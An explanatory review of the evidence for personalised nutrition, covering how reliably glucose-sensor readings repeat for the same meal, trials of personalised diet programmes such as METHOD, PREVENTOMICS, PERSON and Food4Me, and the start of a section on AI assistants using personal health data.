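The user with two weeks of sensor data could eat oatmeal on Monday and toast on Tuesday, and compare the readings. But the comparison is only useful if each food gives a similar reading the next time she eats it.

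### Predicting the rise after a meal

Zeevi and colleagues (2015), at Israel's Weizmann Institute, made the best-known case for personal glucose advice in *Personalized Nutrition by Prediction of Glycemic Responses*. They gave 800 adults glucose sensors and asked them to record everything they ate. People responded very differently to similar meals. One participant's glucose rose sharply after a banana but not after a cookie, and another's did the opposite, as Daanje, Siebelink and colleagues (2023) recount in *Are postprandial glucose responses sufficiently person-specific to use in personalized dietary advice?*

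The Weizmann team trained an algorithm to predict each response from the contents of the meal, blood tests, body measurements, activity and gut bacteria. For participants whose data the algorithm had not seen, its predictions correlated with the measured responses at 0.68, compared with 0.38 for predictions from carbohydrate content alone. In a separate group of 100 people the correlation was 0.70, so the predictions accounted for about half of the variation (0.70² = 0.49). Another 26 people followed personal diets based on this approach, and their glucose responses fell. According to Daanje and colleagues, the algorithm also predicted responses better than nutritional content did in an American group.

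PREDICT 1, published by Berry and colleagues in 2020, gave identical test meals to 1,002 healthy adults in the UK. The standard deviation of their glucose responses was 68 per cent of the average response. A machine-learning model predicted these responses from the meal, its timing, sleep, exercise, genes and gut bacteria, and its predictions had a correlation of 0.77 with the measured values. The researchers checked their findings in 100 people in the United States.

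These are good results, but neither correlation shows how well a model ranks foods for one person, because each pools many people's responses to many meals. A model can score well by learning that pasta raises glucose more than eggs do, and that some people have large rises after almost everything. If twenty foods raised glucose in the same order for ten people, but some people's rises were twice as large as others', a model could predict their responses almost perfectly even though the best foods for keeping glucose low would be the same for all ten.

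The gut test adds less than its marketing implies. In PREDICT 1, gut bacteria explained 6.0 per cent of the variation in glucose responses, while the meal's fat, protein, carbohydrate and fibre explained 15.4 per cent. Bacteria can help someone choose between rice and potatoes only if they change her response to one food more than to the other. The Weizmann group reported one such interaction in a study of 20 people, whose gut bacteria were associated with whether white or sourdough bread raised their glucose more. Genetic diet advice depends on the same kind of interaction, and many gene–diet interactions disappeared in larger trials, so a finding in 20 people needs repeating before anyone uses it to choose bread.

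### The same meal a week later

Personal food rankings assume that a person's responses to the same meal vary much less than her responses to different meals. Hengist, Ong and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Imprecision nutrition?*, using data from two feeding studies at the US National Institutes of Health. Thirty adults without diabetes lived on a research ward and ate from the same seven-day menu twice, so each meal was repeated about a week later at a similar time of day. The menus covered four diets: one high in ultra-processed food, one of unprocessed food, a low-fat plant-based diet and a very low-carbohydrate ketogenic diet. Some participants wore both Abbott and Dexcom glucose sensors.

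Across 1,189 responses to repeated meals, the correlation between the first and second responses was 0.46 on the Abbott sensor and 0.45 on the Dexcom. In 95 per cent of the pairs, the two responses were within about 30 mg/dL of each other. That is a large margin, since even a glucose drink raised these participants' glucose by an average of only about 40 mg/dL.

The researchers also compared how much a person's responses varied across repeats of the same meal and across different meals. The figures are standard deviations in mg/dL, and each P value is for that comparison.

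| Sensor | Same meal, repeated | Different meals, week 1 | Different meals, week 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abbott | 10.1 | 11.7 (P = 0.01) | 10.6 (P = 0.43) |
| Dexcom | 11.2 | 10.9 (P = 0.62) | 11.0 (P = 0.73) |

Glucose responses to different meals varied significantly more than responses to repeats of the same meal in only one of the four comparisons, and the gap there was small. The preprint *Imprecision nutrition?* by Hengist, Ong and colleagues (2023) compared breakfasts only with other breakfasts on the same diet, and lunches and dinners in the same way, so the result doesn't mean that a bowl of rice and an omelette have the same effect. It does show that one sensor reading is weak evidence of which of several broadly similar meals suits a person. That is still a problem for a personal food list, which needs to distinguish between similar meals to be useful, because people can learn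 without a sensor that rice contains more carbohydrate than eggs.

Participants could eat as much or as little as they liked, so the repeated meals may not have been identical. But they tended to eat similar amounts both times, and the preprint's results barely changed when the team kept only pairs of meals within 100 calories of each other. Snacks are harder to account for because nobody recorded when people ate them. On days with little snacking, the correlation rose to 0.59 on the Abbott sensor but only to 0.48 on the Dexcom.

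The team found that starting glucose, the amount of carbohydrate eaten, snacks, exercise and the time taken over the meal together explained no more than 25 per cent of the difference between repeats. The order in which people ate the parts of a meal, their sleep and small movements after eating may also matter. Some of the variation comes from the sensors, whose readings after a test drink or test meal had a correlation of only about 0.7 with glucose in blood drawn at the same time.

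People at home sleep, move and eat less regularly than patients on a ward, so their readings probably vary even more.

### How many times would she have to eat it?

A correlation of 0.46 between repeats makes it possible to estimate how much of an unusual reading will survive. If readings vary by about the same amount each week,

expected next reading = average + correlation × (first reading − average).

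Suppose the user's glucose reading after oatmeal is 20 mg/dL above her average. The best guess for the next time she eats it is 0.46 × 20, or about 9 mg/dL above average. The other 11 mg/dL was probably chance. This is regression to the mean, which also makes a patient's blood pressure fall after she enters a trial on a day when it was unusually high. If the user replaces oatmeal after one high reading with a food that happened to give a low one, part of her apparent improvement will be due to chance.

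The preprint shows the effect in real meals. On the Abbott sensor, the third of meals with the lowest responses in the first week were 93 per cent below the average for all meals. When people ate those meals again, the responses were only 48 per cent below average. The highest third fell from 99 to 59 per cent above average. About half of each difference remained, so the readings had some value. But the comparison included both ketogenic and high-carbohydrate meals, and part of that difference was predictable from a nutrition label.

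Repeating a meal and averaging the readings reduces the noise. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of an average of k readings when single readings have a correlation of r:

reliability = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r).

With r = 0.46 between single readings of the same meal, the reliability of the average is 0.63 for two readings, 0.77 for four and 0.81 for five. If 0.8 is good enough, she needs to eat each meal about five times. Her two weeks of data contain about 42 main meals, enough to test eight different meals that many times if she eats no others.

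Even five repeats is probably optimistic. The 0.46 comes from pooling different people and very different diets, and both make repeats look more consistent than they would be if one person were choosing between similar breakfasts. The table allows a rough check. In the most favourable of its four comparisons, repeats of the same meal had a standard deviation of 10.1 mg/dL and different meals 11.7. The share of the variation that comes from real differences between the meals is then about

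1 − 10.1² / 11.7² = 0.25.

With a reliability of 0.25 for a single reading, she would need about twelve repeats to reach 0.8. The Dexcom figures show no real difference between meals, so no number of repeats would help. These calculations are inexact because they use averages over a small group, but they all suggest that two weeks of ordinary eating would include far too few repeats.

The number of times she needs to try each food also depends on how large a difference she wants to find. Suppose oatmeal truly raises her glucose by 10 mg/dL more than toast, and single readings after the same meal have a standard deviation of 11 mg/dL. If she tries each once, she will get them in the wrong order about one time in four. If she tries each five times, the risk falls to about one in thirteen. If the true difference were 30 mg/dL, trying each once would usually put them in the right order.

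Hengist and colleagues conclude that two repeats are too few, and describe how many are enough as a critical question for future research. *Adaptive Precision Nutrition*, a 2026 review, makes the same point with an invented example, in which two similar responses to a test meal suggest but do not establish that a person is consistent. Hengist and colleagues also suggest that low reliability may explain why trials of whole diet programmes built on glucose predictions have found small benefits or none.

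### Why some studies look more encouraging

Merino, Linenberg and colleagues (2022) reached a more positive conclusion in *Validity of continuous glucose monitoring for categorizing glycemic responses to diet*. Several of the researchers worked for Zoe, a company that sells personalised nutrition advice. 394 participants from PREDICT 1 each wore two sensors, one on each arm. The two sensors' readings for a standard meal typically differed by 3.7 per cent when both were the same brand and by 12.5 per cent when the brands were different, measured as the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean).

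The sensors also ranked meals similarly. Merino and colleagues measured this with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree on every pair of meals and 0 when they agree on half the pairs. Tau averaged 0.87 for two sensors of the same brand, meaning they put about 93 per cent of pairs in the same order. For different brands it was 0.68, or about 84 per cent. An earlier study of 16 people by Hall's group at the National Institutes of Health found much poorer agreement between brands, with a tau of 0.43.

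This is consistent with the results from the ward, because two sensors worn during one breakfast record the same response, after the same night's sleep. They can agree almost perfectly even if the wearer responds quite differently to that breakfast tomorrow. Merino and colleagues also measured people's responses to the same glucose drink on different days, and the coefficient of variation was 29.5 per cent, about eight times the figure for two sensors worn at once. They conclude that the variation comes from the person and the meal, not the device. That reflects well on the device, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know how she will respond next week.

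Agreement between two sensors doesn't prove that either is correct, because two sensors of the same brand may have the same error. Hengist and colleagues found that sensor readings differed from blood readings by at least as much as readings after repeats of the same meal differed from each other, though they had few blood tests for comparison.

Simple test foods may also give more consistent results than real meals. Zeevi and colleagues found correlations above 0.7 between repeats of a glucose drink or a bread breakfast. Drinks and muffins have a fixed recipe, and people often have them after an overnight fast, so no earlier meal affects the result. Researchers can also design test foods to differ widely. The standard meals in PREDICT 1 ranged from 28 to 95 g of carbohydrate, so they are easier to rank than seven ordinary dinners.

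Yet simple foods don't always give consistent results. Researchers at Tufts University gave healthy adults 50 g of white bread on three occasions, and Patient Care, a medical news outlet, reported about 43 per cent variation within individuals and 17 per cent between them.

Similar data can look consistent or inconsistent depending on the statistic used. The correlation between repeat readings depends on how much people differ from one another as well as on how consistent each person is. Suppose each person's readings have a standard deviation of 10 mg/dL from day to day. If people's true averages have a standard deviation of 20 mg/dL, the correlation is 20² / (20² + 10²) = 0.8. If the true averages have a standard deviation of only 5 mg/dL, the correlation drops to 0.2, even though each person's readings vary as much as before. Zeevi's 800 participants ranged from people with normal glucose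 to people with prediabetes, which would push the correlation up.

The same caution applies to another figure from the ward. Hengist and colleagues report intraclass correlations of 0.28 for the Abbott sensor and 0.17 for the Dexcom, which they interpret as poor reliability. Their formula measures how well a single response distinguishes one person from another, after allowing for the meal, not how well it distinguishes one of her meals from another. Averaging also helps much more with comparing people, because every meal she eats contributes to her average. By the Spearman–Brown formula, 28 meals would give a reliability of about 0.92 on the Abbott sensor and 0.85 on the Dexcom, if the sensor doesn't read consistently too high or too low. Two weeks of readings may therefore show fairly well whether her glucose tends to run higher than other people's, but still be a poor guide to which breakfast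 she should eat.

### Potatoes, grapes and insulin resistance

The best recent evidence for stable differences between people comes from Stanford. Michael Snyder, Tracey McLaughlin and their colleagues gave 55 adults without type 2 diabetes rice, bread, potato, pasta, black beans, grapes and mixed berries, testing each food on two separate mornings after 10 to 12 hours without food. They report in *Individual variations in glycemic responses to carbohydrates and underlying metabolic physiology* (2025) that rice raised glucose most overall, but the food that raised it most varied from person to person.

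They also gave participants detailed metabolic tests. People whose glucose rose most after potatoes tended to be insulin resistant, meaning their cells respond weakly to insulin, the hormone that moves glucose out of the blood. Those who reacted most to grapes tended to be more insulin sensitive. Random sensor noise wouldn't be expected to correlate with a separate laboratory test, so this is evidence that part of the pattern is real. It is weaker evidence for links with individual foods, such as between bread and high blood pressure, because the team looked for many associations in only 55 people. The published abstract also doesn't include a figure for how closely the two repeats agreed, so the study can't be used to show better reliability than the ward's 0.46.

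*Insulin Resistance Modifies the Glycemic Impact of Carbohydrate Across Distinct Meal Contexts* (2026) gives partial support. At set breakfasts and lunches, carbohydrate raised glucose more steeply in people with greater insulin resistance, but this pattern was not evident at dinners that participants chose themselves. All the meals came from one group of participants, so the lunch results are not an independent replication of the breakfast results.

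If these findings hold up, insulin resistance affects how a person's glucose responds to food. But many people have insulin resistance, and a doctor can look for signs of it with ordinary blood tests. A steeper response to carbohydrate also doesn't necessarily change how foods rank by their effect on a person's glucose. It may just make the difference between a large and a small portion of rice matter more.

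Snyder goes further in a Stanford Medicine article (Digitale, 2025), saying that a person's subtype of prediabetes "could determine the foods you should and should not eat". The study didn't test whether following a diet matched to their subtype improved people's health. McLaughlin suggests, more modestly, that the ratio between someone's responses to potatoes and grapes might reveal insulin resistance, which exercise, weight loss and some medicines can treat. The sensor would then help to find people who need those treatments, without having to identify their ideal foods.

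### A nine-week test in Wageningen

The RepEAT study at Wageningen University in the Netherlands tested whether glucose responses are personal enough to guide advice. Daanje and colleagues enrolled 63 adults aged 45 to 75 who were overweight or obese but had no diabetes, and 53 completed the study. For nine weeks, the university supplied 90 to 95 per cent of their food. Participants followed the same three-week menu three times, with fixed mealtimes and at least two hours between meals and snacks.

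Participants ate each bread on the same weekday and at the same time of day. They had wholegrain bread one week, refined bread another and sourdough another, then repeated the cycle. With three rounds, researchers can check whether a person who reacts most to sourdough in the first round also does so in the second and third. This addresses which bread suits one person much more directly than a correlation pooled over everybody's meals does.

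RepEAT would not settle every case. If single readings have a reliability of 0.46, three repeats raise it to about 0.72. That is useful for detecting a pattern across 53 people but leaves some doubt about each person. Glucose also drifts during the day without food, so a control condition would make the test stricter. *Are there interindividual differences in the reactive hypoglycaemia response to breakfast?* describes a small trial of this kind, in which 12 men ate the same breakfast twice and skipped breakfast twice, in random order.

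Wageningen University's registry entry for the trial, *The RepEAT Study*, lists December 2022 as the end date. The trial is the most direct test of personal food rankings, but no results on its main question appear to be public as of December 2026.

### Is a flatter curve healthier?

Even if the user repeated her breakfasts often enough to find one that reliably keeps her glucose low, she would still need a reason to think eating it would make her healthier.

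Higher glucose responses are associated with type 2 diabetes and heart disease. But people who are becoming insulin resistant tend to have both higher peaks and a higher risk of disease, so the association doesn't show that lowering the peaks would protect someone whose glucose is normal. *Beyond Diabetes*, a 2026 review that is otherwise hopeful about sensors for people without diabetes, says that individual variation "is not in itself evidence of harm".

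The closest thing to a direct test of whether smaller glucose rises prevent disease used acarbose, a drug that slows the digestion of starch and so reduces the rise in glucose after meals. The ACE trial randomly assigned 6,522 Chinese adults with heart disease and impaired glucose tolerance, a stage between normal glucose and diabetes, to acarbose or a placebo. After a median of five years, fewer people on acarbose had developed diabetes, but heart attacks, strokes and other cardiovascular events were about as common in both groups. These people were at much higher risk than a healthy adult who buys a sensor out of curiosity. No trial appears to have shown that reducing glucose rises prevents disease in people with normal glucose.

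Choosing food by glucose alone can also make a diet worse. *Personalized glucose prediction using in situ data only* notes that adding fat to a meal tends to reduce the glucose response, so bread with plenty of butter may give a lower reading than bread without it. The sensor doesn't measure cholesterol, fibre or vitamins. Someone who follows it closely could give up fruit and beans, despite good evidence for eating them, because of a few high readings that might not happen again.

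## Do personalised diet programmes beat good general advice?

An algorithm that predicted the user's glucose perfectly might still not improve her health. She would have to follow its advice, and lowering her glucose would have to benefit her. That benefit would also have to be greater than she could get from ordinary healthy-eating advice.

The Weizmann Institute's first trial of its algorithm mainly tested whether it could predict glucose responses. The 26 participants spent one week on a diet meant to keep their glucose low and another on a diet meant to raise it. Martinsen and Brennan (2025) report in *Key evidence for personalised nutrition* that glucose responses were significantly lower in the "good" week for 10 of the 12 people whose menus came from the algorithm. The same was true for 8 of the 14 whose menus came from experts who had seen their earlier readings. So predictions for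 single meals can carry over to a week of eating. But the trial doesn't show that the algorithm beats ordinary advice, because no dietitian recommends a diet designed to raise glucose.

### What the comparison group gets

A trial of a personalised programme can only show how its participants did compared with people who got something else. Roughly,

difference between groups = better match + better diet + more support + belief.

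"Better match" is the benefit of having a plan made for this person rather than for somebody else, which is what the companies promise. "Better diet" is the benefit anyone would get from the same menu. "Support" covers coaching, reminders and the app, and "belief" covers the effects of people thinking the plan was made for their bodies.

Suppose people on a personalised programme lose 4 kg. With invented figures, the same programme could look very good or almost useless:

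| The comparison group gets | It loses | Apparent benefit | The benefit may come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 0 kg | 4 kg | Match, diet, support, belief |
| A leaflet | 1 kg | 3 kg | Match, diet, support, belief |
| Equally intensive general coaching | 3 kg | 1 kg | Match, diet, belief |
| Sham personalisation with equal coaching | 3.5 kg | 0.5 kg | Match, diet |

A trial that compares a personalised programme with a leaflet is useful to someone deciding whether to buy the programme or read the free guidelines, but it is a poor test of whether gut bacteria or genes had anything to do with the result. Giving both groups equal coaching removes the difference in support, but people still know whether they sent off a sample and got a plan "for their body" in return.

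Sham personalisation deals with that by giving the comparison group advice that is presented as personal but not based on their data. Even then, the personalised group might do better because their menus contain more vegetables. The cleanest sham would give each person in the comparison group a plan calculated from another participant's data, so that both groups got the same mix of diets and differed only in whether the diet matched the person. DIETFITS and POINTS came close to this by comparing people on diets that matched their genes with people on diets that didn't.

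### Zoe's programme against a leaflet

*Effects of a personalized nutrition program on cardiometabolic health* (Bermingham, Linenberg and colleagues, 2024) reports the METHOD trial, which randomly assigned 347 US adults to Zoe's programme or to standard advice for 18 weeks. People in the programme wore a glucose sensor, ate test muffins, pricked a finger afterwards to measure blood fat, and posted a stool sample. An algorithm used these results and each person's health history to score every food from 0 to 100. The control group got the US dietary guidelines as a digital leaflet, a short video, online resources and a weekly email from a coach.

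The trial's two primary outcomes were triglycerides, a type of blood fat, and LDL cholesterol. Triglycerides fell by 0.13 mmol/L more in the programme group (P = 0.016), but LDL cholesterol did not differ. The programme group also lost 2.46 kg more weight (95 per cent interval 1.25 to 3.67 kg) and 2.35 cm more from the waist. Their diet quality rose by 7 points more on a 100-point scale. HbA1c, a measure of average glucose over the past few months, differed by only 0.05 percentage points. Blood pressure, fasting glucose and insulin did not differ.

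These are useful gains, but we can't attribute them to the personal scores. Bermingham and colleagues didn't match the two groups for contact or intensity, because they wanted to test the whole product. For the first four weeks, the programme group had only general lessons in the app, on topics such as fibre, wholegrains and eating more plants. Participants received their personal scores in week 6, along with a call from a member of staff and another 12 weeks of lessons.

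People in the programme group reported cutting 162 more calories a day than people in the control group did. Over 16 weeks that is about 18,000 calories, roughly the energy in 2.4 kg of body fat. Eating less could therefore explain the entire difference in weight. The food scores may have helped people eat less, but so may the lessons, and the trial cannot separate their effects.

The 35 participants who followed the programme most closely lost even more, 4.1 kg, while the 39 controls who best followed the guidelines lost 0.4 kg. But the researchers selected these people after the trial had begun and used a different measure of adherence in each group, so this is no longer a randomised comparison.

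Zoe also had a commercial interest in the result because it sells the programme. Some of the researchers list Zoe as their affiliation, and part of the recruitment was through its mailing lists. Only 225 of the 347 participants returned for the final visit on schedule, which adds some uncertainty.

### When both groups get the same help

The Personal Diet Study in New York tested whether the Weizmann algorithm helped people lose weight. The researchers randomly assigned 204 adults with prediabetes or moderately controlled type 2 diabetes, all overweight or obese, to a low-fat diet or a personalised one. Both groups received equal coaching, with 14 group counselling sessions, a target of 500 calories a day below their needs and the same app. The personalised group also saw a green, yellow or red score for each meal, based on the meal's predicted effect on their blood glucose.

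After six months the low-fat group had lost 4.3 per cent of their weight and the personalised group 3.3 per cent. The 95 per cent interval for the difference ran from a 2.5-point advantage for the low-fat diet to a 0.4-point advantage for the personalised one, which is less than 400 g for a participant of average weight (94 kg). About a quarter of participants did not complete the trial, which makes the interval less reliable, but a worthwhile benefit from the personalised diet is still unlikely.

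Martinsen and Brennan list a report on 156 people that compared the same kind of personalised diet with a low-fat one. The two groups did not differ in their glucose swings or in HbA1c. These results are relevant because a defender of the algorithm could reply that it predicts glucose, not weight, and Martinsen and Brennan make a similar point.

An Israeli trial had a better result for personalised diets. Ben-Yacov and colleagues assigned 225 adults with prediabetes to a diet personalised by an algorithm or a Mediterranean diet for six months, with a dietitian's support in both groups. On the personalised diet, daily time with blood glucose above 140 mg/dL fell by 1.3 hours and HbA1c fell by 0.16 percentage points, compared with 0.3 hours and 0.08 percentage points on the Mediterranean diet.

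The support was similar, so the diet itself probably made the difference. It is less clear whether matching the diet to each person helped. Bermingham and colleagues note that most people on the personalised diet in that trial ate less carbohydrate and more protein and fat. If nearly everyone got the same advice, a leaflet recommending less carbohydrate might have worked as well. Martinsen and Brennan ask for evidence that these algorithms do more than that. A trial could test this by adding a third group that follows an ordinary low-carbohydrate diet with the same support.

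### Identical boxes

The closest thing to a sham comparison is the Danish PREVENTOMICS trial, which Aldubayan, Pigsborg and colleagues (2022) describe in *A double-blinded, randomized, parallel intervention to evaluate biomarker-based nutrition plans*. They measured 51 substances in the blood and urine of 100 adults with overweight or obesity and tested their saliva for 35 gene variants. An algorithm then placed each person in one of five groups, such as "inflammation" or "lipid metabolism".

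Everyone received boxes with 12 meals a week for ten weeks. The food suited the person's group in the personalised arm and followed general recommendations in the control arm. The boxes looked the same, and neither the participants nor the researchers knew who was getting which. Both arms also got two or three app messages a week, but the personalised messages prompted specific actions while the others mostly gave information.

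The personalised group lost 2.1 kg of fat and the control group lost 2.0 kg. The interval for the difference ran from 1.2 kg in favour of personalisation to 0.9 kg in favour of the control, so a small benefit remains possible. Total weight loss was 3.1 kg with personalisation and 3.3 kg without.

The comparison group matters a great deal, as these figures and METHOD's show. Zoe's participants lost 2.2 kg in 18 weeks, and the Danish participants lost more in ten. Yet METHOD found a benefit and PREVENTOMICS didn't, because METHOD's leaflet group gained 0.3 kg while the Danish controls ate healthy free meals and lost as much as the participants on personalised diets. The two trials recruited different people, so the comparison is rough, but most of Zoe's advantage in weight could have disappeared if the leaflet group had done better.

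The same project later ran four-month trials in Poland and the UK. According to *Cost‐Effectiveness of Personalised Nutrition in Adults With Overweight and Obesity*, the researchers again designed the control programme to resemble the personalised ones so they could isolate the effect of personalisation.

### PERSON and the prediction that came out backwards

*Cardiometabolic health improvements upon dietary intervention are driven by tissue-specific insulin resistance* (Trouwborst, Gijbels and colleagues, 2023) reports the PERSON trial, which included 242 adults whose insulin resistance was mainly in the muscles or mainly in the liver. The researchers expected the muscle group to do best on a diet rich in monounsaturated fat, the main fat in olive oil, and the liver group to do best on a low-fat diet with plenty of protein and fibre. They assigned half the participants to the diet expected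 to suit them best and half to the other diet. Both diets were carefully planned, and all participants had weekly counselling and received key foods for 12 weeks.

The primary outcome was the disposition index, which combines how well the body responds to insulin with how much insulin it produces. The groups did not differ significantly on this index (P = 0.109). The people on the reverse match improved more on several secondary outcomes, including insulin sensitivity, triglycerides and a marker of inflammation.

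So the effect of each diet may well depend on the type of insulin resistance, but in the opposite direction from what the researchers predicted. They had based their prediction partly on a later analysis of another trial, and companies often base their products on this kind of evidence. A company that had acted on the prediction would have given its customers the less effective diet.

Regression to the mean may also explain part of the result, since it would produce a similar pattern even if the match did nothing. The reverse-match group started out worse on several measures and finished level with the other group. Its fasting insulin fell from 52.7 to 46.0 pmol/L, while the other group's fell from 47.5 to 46.0. Regression to the mean doesn't explain everything, because muscle insulin sensitivity ended higher in the reverse-match group. Still, a new trial should test the reversed prediction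 before anyone uses it to choose a diet.

Food and ingredient companies, including Danone Nutricia, FrieslandCampina and DSM, helped fund the study, according to Nutrition Insight's *Dietary breakthrough*. Reviews have begun to present the finding with confidence. *Metabolic Phenotypes, Genotypes, and Gut Microbiome Signatures in Obesity* says participants responded "much better" to the reversed diets, though it mentions that the study missed its primary outcome.

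### Food4Me adds one layer at a time

Most programmes combine several kinds of data, so even a successful trial can't show which of them helped. Food4Me is the main exception. Celis-Morales, Livingstone and colleagues (2017), in *Effect of personalized nutrition on health-related behaviour change*, randomly assigned 1,607 adults in seven European countries to one of four kinds of online advice for six months:

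- general guidelines on diet, weight and activity;
- feedback on the person's own diet;
- the same feedback plus body measurements and blood markers;
- all of that plus five gene variants.

The feedback on diet was simple. Participants filled in a questionnaire about what they ate, and nutritionists used decision trees to find the nutrients furthest from the recommended range and the foods responsible. Someone who ate too much salt, for example, would hear which of her usual foods it came from.

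Taken together, the three personalised groups ate 8.5 per cent less red meat and 6.3 per cent less salt than the group with general guidelines, and scored 1.27 points higher on the 100-point Healthy Eating Index. Adding blood markers and body measurements to the feedback made no detectable difference, and neither did adding genetic data.

The improvements are small, and they were measured with the same sort of questionnaire that generated the advice. People who have just read that they eat too much red meat may report eating less without doing so. Blood levels of carotenoids, pigments found in fruit and vegetables, also improved at three months, and that result doesn't depend on anyone's memory. Body weight was also lower at three months but not significantly lower at six, by which time about a fifth of participants had dropped out.

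This kind of personalisation only tells each person how far her diet is from the target and what would bring her closer. The target for salt is much the same for everybody, and the feedback doesn't depend on how anyone's body responds to food. The user with the DNA report could get most of the benefit by describing what she eats in a normal week.

### A favourable review and its own tables

Martinsen and Brennan reviewed 24 randomised trials, including METHOD, PERSON, Food4Me and the Danish PREVENTOMICS trial. They conclude that personalised nutrition "consistently improved dietary quality" and significantly improved metabolic markers, although few trials found a difference in weight.

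But their tables show that in ten of the 24 trials, the personalised and comparison groups did not differ significantly on the primary outcome. "Consistently" is too strong even for diet, the primary outcome in eight trials. In two of those the groups did not differ, and in another the only nutrient that changed was sodium, among carriers of one gene variant. The tables also list PERSON's reverse-match group as the personalised arm and the group on the predicted match as the control, so a failed prediction appears as a success for personalisation.

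The review's most positive findings are for algorithms that target glucose, where it reports improvements in four of five trials. Those four include the Weizmann trial that used a deliberately bad diet for comparison, and METHOD, which used a leaflet. The other two, Ben-Yacov's trial and a crossover trial, used a Mediterranean diet. In the crossover trial, 23 people with newly diagnosed diabetes spent two weeks on each diet. Sixteen people then stayed on the personalised diet for six months, and 61 per cent went into remission, but that part had no control group.

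Counting significant results is crude because a small trial can easily miss a modest benefit. Pooling the trials helps. *Modest Effects of Personalized Nutrition on Cardiometabolic Risk* (2026), a conference abstract, combined 15 trials with 2,351 adults whose advice drew on at least one biological measure. Personalised groups lost 1.27 kg more than controls (interval 0.16 to 2.38 kg) and slightly more body fat. Waist size, blood fats and glucose markers did not differ.

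The pooled estimate of 1.27 kg is probably the fairest single measure of what the programmes do for weight, but pooling doesn't correct weak comparisons. In nearly half of the trials, the control group either followed a specific dietary pattern or had no nutritional counselling, which makes the average hard to interpret. Some of the 1.27 kg may come from the extra attention that people in the programmes received.

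There is very little trial evidence on children. Cochrane's 2025 review *What are the effects of precision nutrition-based interventions for managing obesity* found two trials with 105 children and adolescents, lasting one to three months. The estimated effect on body mass index was a fall of 1.4 points in the under-tens and a rise of 3 points in the older group. Both confidence intervals included zero, and the reviewers call the evidence very uncertain.

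### What believing the report can do

Turnwald and colleagues (2019), in *Learning one's genetic risk changes physiology independent of actual genetic risk*, tested the effect of believing a genetic result separately from the effect of the genes themselves. They read volunteers' genes but assigned the reported results at random, telling some people they had a high-risk variant for obesity and others they had a protective one. In one experiment, 116 people did an exercise test after hearing that their genes affected their capacity for exercise. In the other, 107 people ate after hearing that their genes affected how full food made them feel.

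The volunteers' bodies shifted towards the result they had been given. In the first experiment, their running endurance and measures of heart and lung function changed. In the second, physical signs of fullness changed, and so did how full they felt. Some of these effects were larger than those of the volunteers' actual genes.

A later experiment found a narrower effect. Vogel, Barthel and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of bogus genetic feedback on subjective and physiological responses*, gave 76 healthy adults invented DNA results and then put them through a mock job interview and mental arithmetic in front of a panel. Those who heard that their genes made them sensitive to stress were more worried and restless, but their heart rate, blood pressure and stress hormones did not differ significantly from those of the other participants. With about 25 people per group, the study could have missed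 a small physical effect. It also concerned stress, so it doesn't directly contradict the findings on exercise and fullness.

Neither study lasted long enough to show whether belief changes anyone's weight. But both give a reason to distrust a diet trial in which people know that their plan "fits their genes", since that belief may help them feel full whether or not the genes matter. Belief can also do harm, as someone who is wrongly told that her genes make exercise hard may stop running sooner.

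Personal data might also motivate people to keep going. In a Canadian trial of 140 adults that Martinsen and Brennan describe, everyone followed a similar lifestyle programme, and one group also received genetic advice. Improvements in attitudes to healthy living lasted a year in that group and faded in the other, but the two groups' weight did not differ. In Food4Me, the groups that saw their own blood results and genes did not change their diets more than the group that didn't, which suggests that seeing this information is not a strong motivator.

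### How far each kind of data has got

**The evidence supports basing advice on a person's own diet, for small improvements in eating.** EatWellUK, a 12-week trial with 210 adults, supports the Food4Me findings. Both groups used the same app, but only one got automated feedback on the weakest parts of their diets. That group's diet quality score rose 3.5 points more than the other's. Body mass index did not change significantly, and neither trial shows a lasting effect on weight or disease.

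The evidence for basing diet advice on blood markers is mixed. The best result comes from an Irish trial of 107 adults, which based its advice on routine measures of glucose, triglycerides, total cholesterol and HDL cholesterol. After 12 weeks, diet quality, LDL cholesterol and triglycerides had improved more with this advice than with population guidelines. Measuring far more in PREVENTOMICS brought no added benefit. A marker can also improve without any benefit to the person. In a German trial, supplements matched to blood tests raised low vitamin D levels, but the personalised group had nine respiratory infections and the placebo group seven. Ordinary blood tests are most useful when they reveal a problem with a known treatment, such as high LDL cholesterol.

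**The evidence does not support using genes to choose a diet.** In one American trial of military personnel, the genetic group had six sessions with a dietitian, while the control group got educational materials and no counselling. Although this design favoured the genetic group, weight loss did not differ significantly between the groups.

**Diets personalised using glucose and gut bacteria are promising for lowering glucose in people with prediabetes, but unproven for everyone else.** Ben-Yacov's trial is good evidence that an algorithm's diet can lower glucose more than a Mediterranean diet does, though perhaps only by cutting carbohydrate. The trial with equal coaching found no advantage for weight. Single glucose readings also repeat poorly, which is another reason for caution about lists of personal foods. Nutrition for Precision Health, a large study by the US National Institutes of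 Health, is meant to improve predictions of how people respond to food, but no main results appear to be public as of December 2026. Gut bacteria have the least evidence of their own because most programmes combine them with clinical data. None of the 24 trials compared the same programme with and without the gut test, as Food4Me did with genes.

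## What do AI assistants do when asked for a personal answer, and why?

Since 23 July 2026, adults in the United States have been able to connect Apple Health and many medical records to ChatGPT, so they no longer have to paste in their health data piece by piece. According to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026), this allows "more informed, personalized conversations". OpenAI had announced the first version in January, in *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026). Hundreds of millions of people a week already ask ChatGPT for health advice, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT now has a space for sharing medical records. Should you?* (2026).

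Other assistants draw on other kinds of personal data. Google's Gemini can use a person's whole web search history, and Meta's assistant uses data from Facebook and Instagram (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2026, *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*).

Some of this information should change the answer. A medical record can show that someone takes warfarin or has coeliac disease, which she might not think to mention when she asks for a recipe. A connected phone can also supply months of step counts and sleep data, but most of that has not been shown to matter for which diet she should choose.

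### Tests that reward a more personal answer

Hruška, Jílková and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Nutritional Counseling*, compared the 2025 and 2026 versions of five freely available model families: ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek, LeChat and Llama. Each model advised four invented patients, who had obesity, osteoporosis, inflammatory bowel disease or endometriosis. Ten experts scored every reply from 1 to 5 on accuracy, personalisation, comprehensiveness, user-friendliness, safety and overall quality.

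ChatGPT and Gemini ranked highest and Llama ranked last. Most of the models had improved since 2025, but personalisation was still the weakest area. All of them tended to suggest Western food, whoever was asking.

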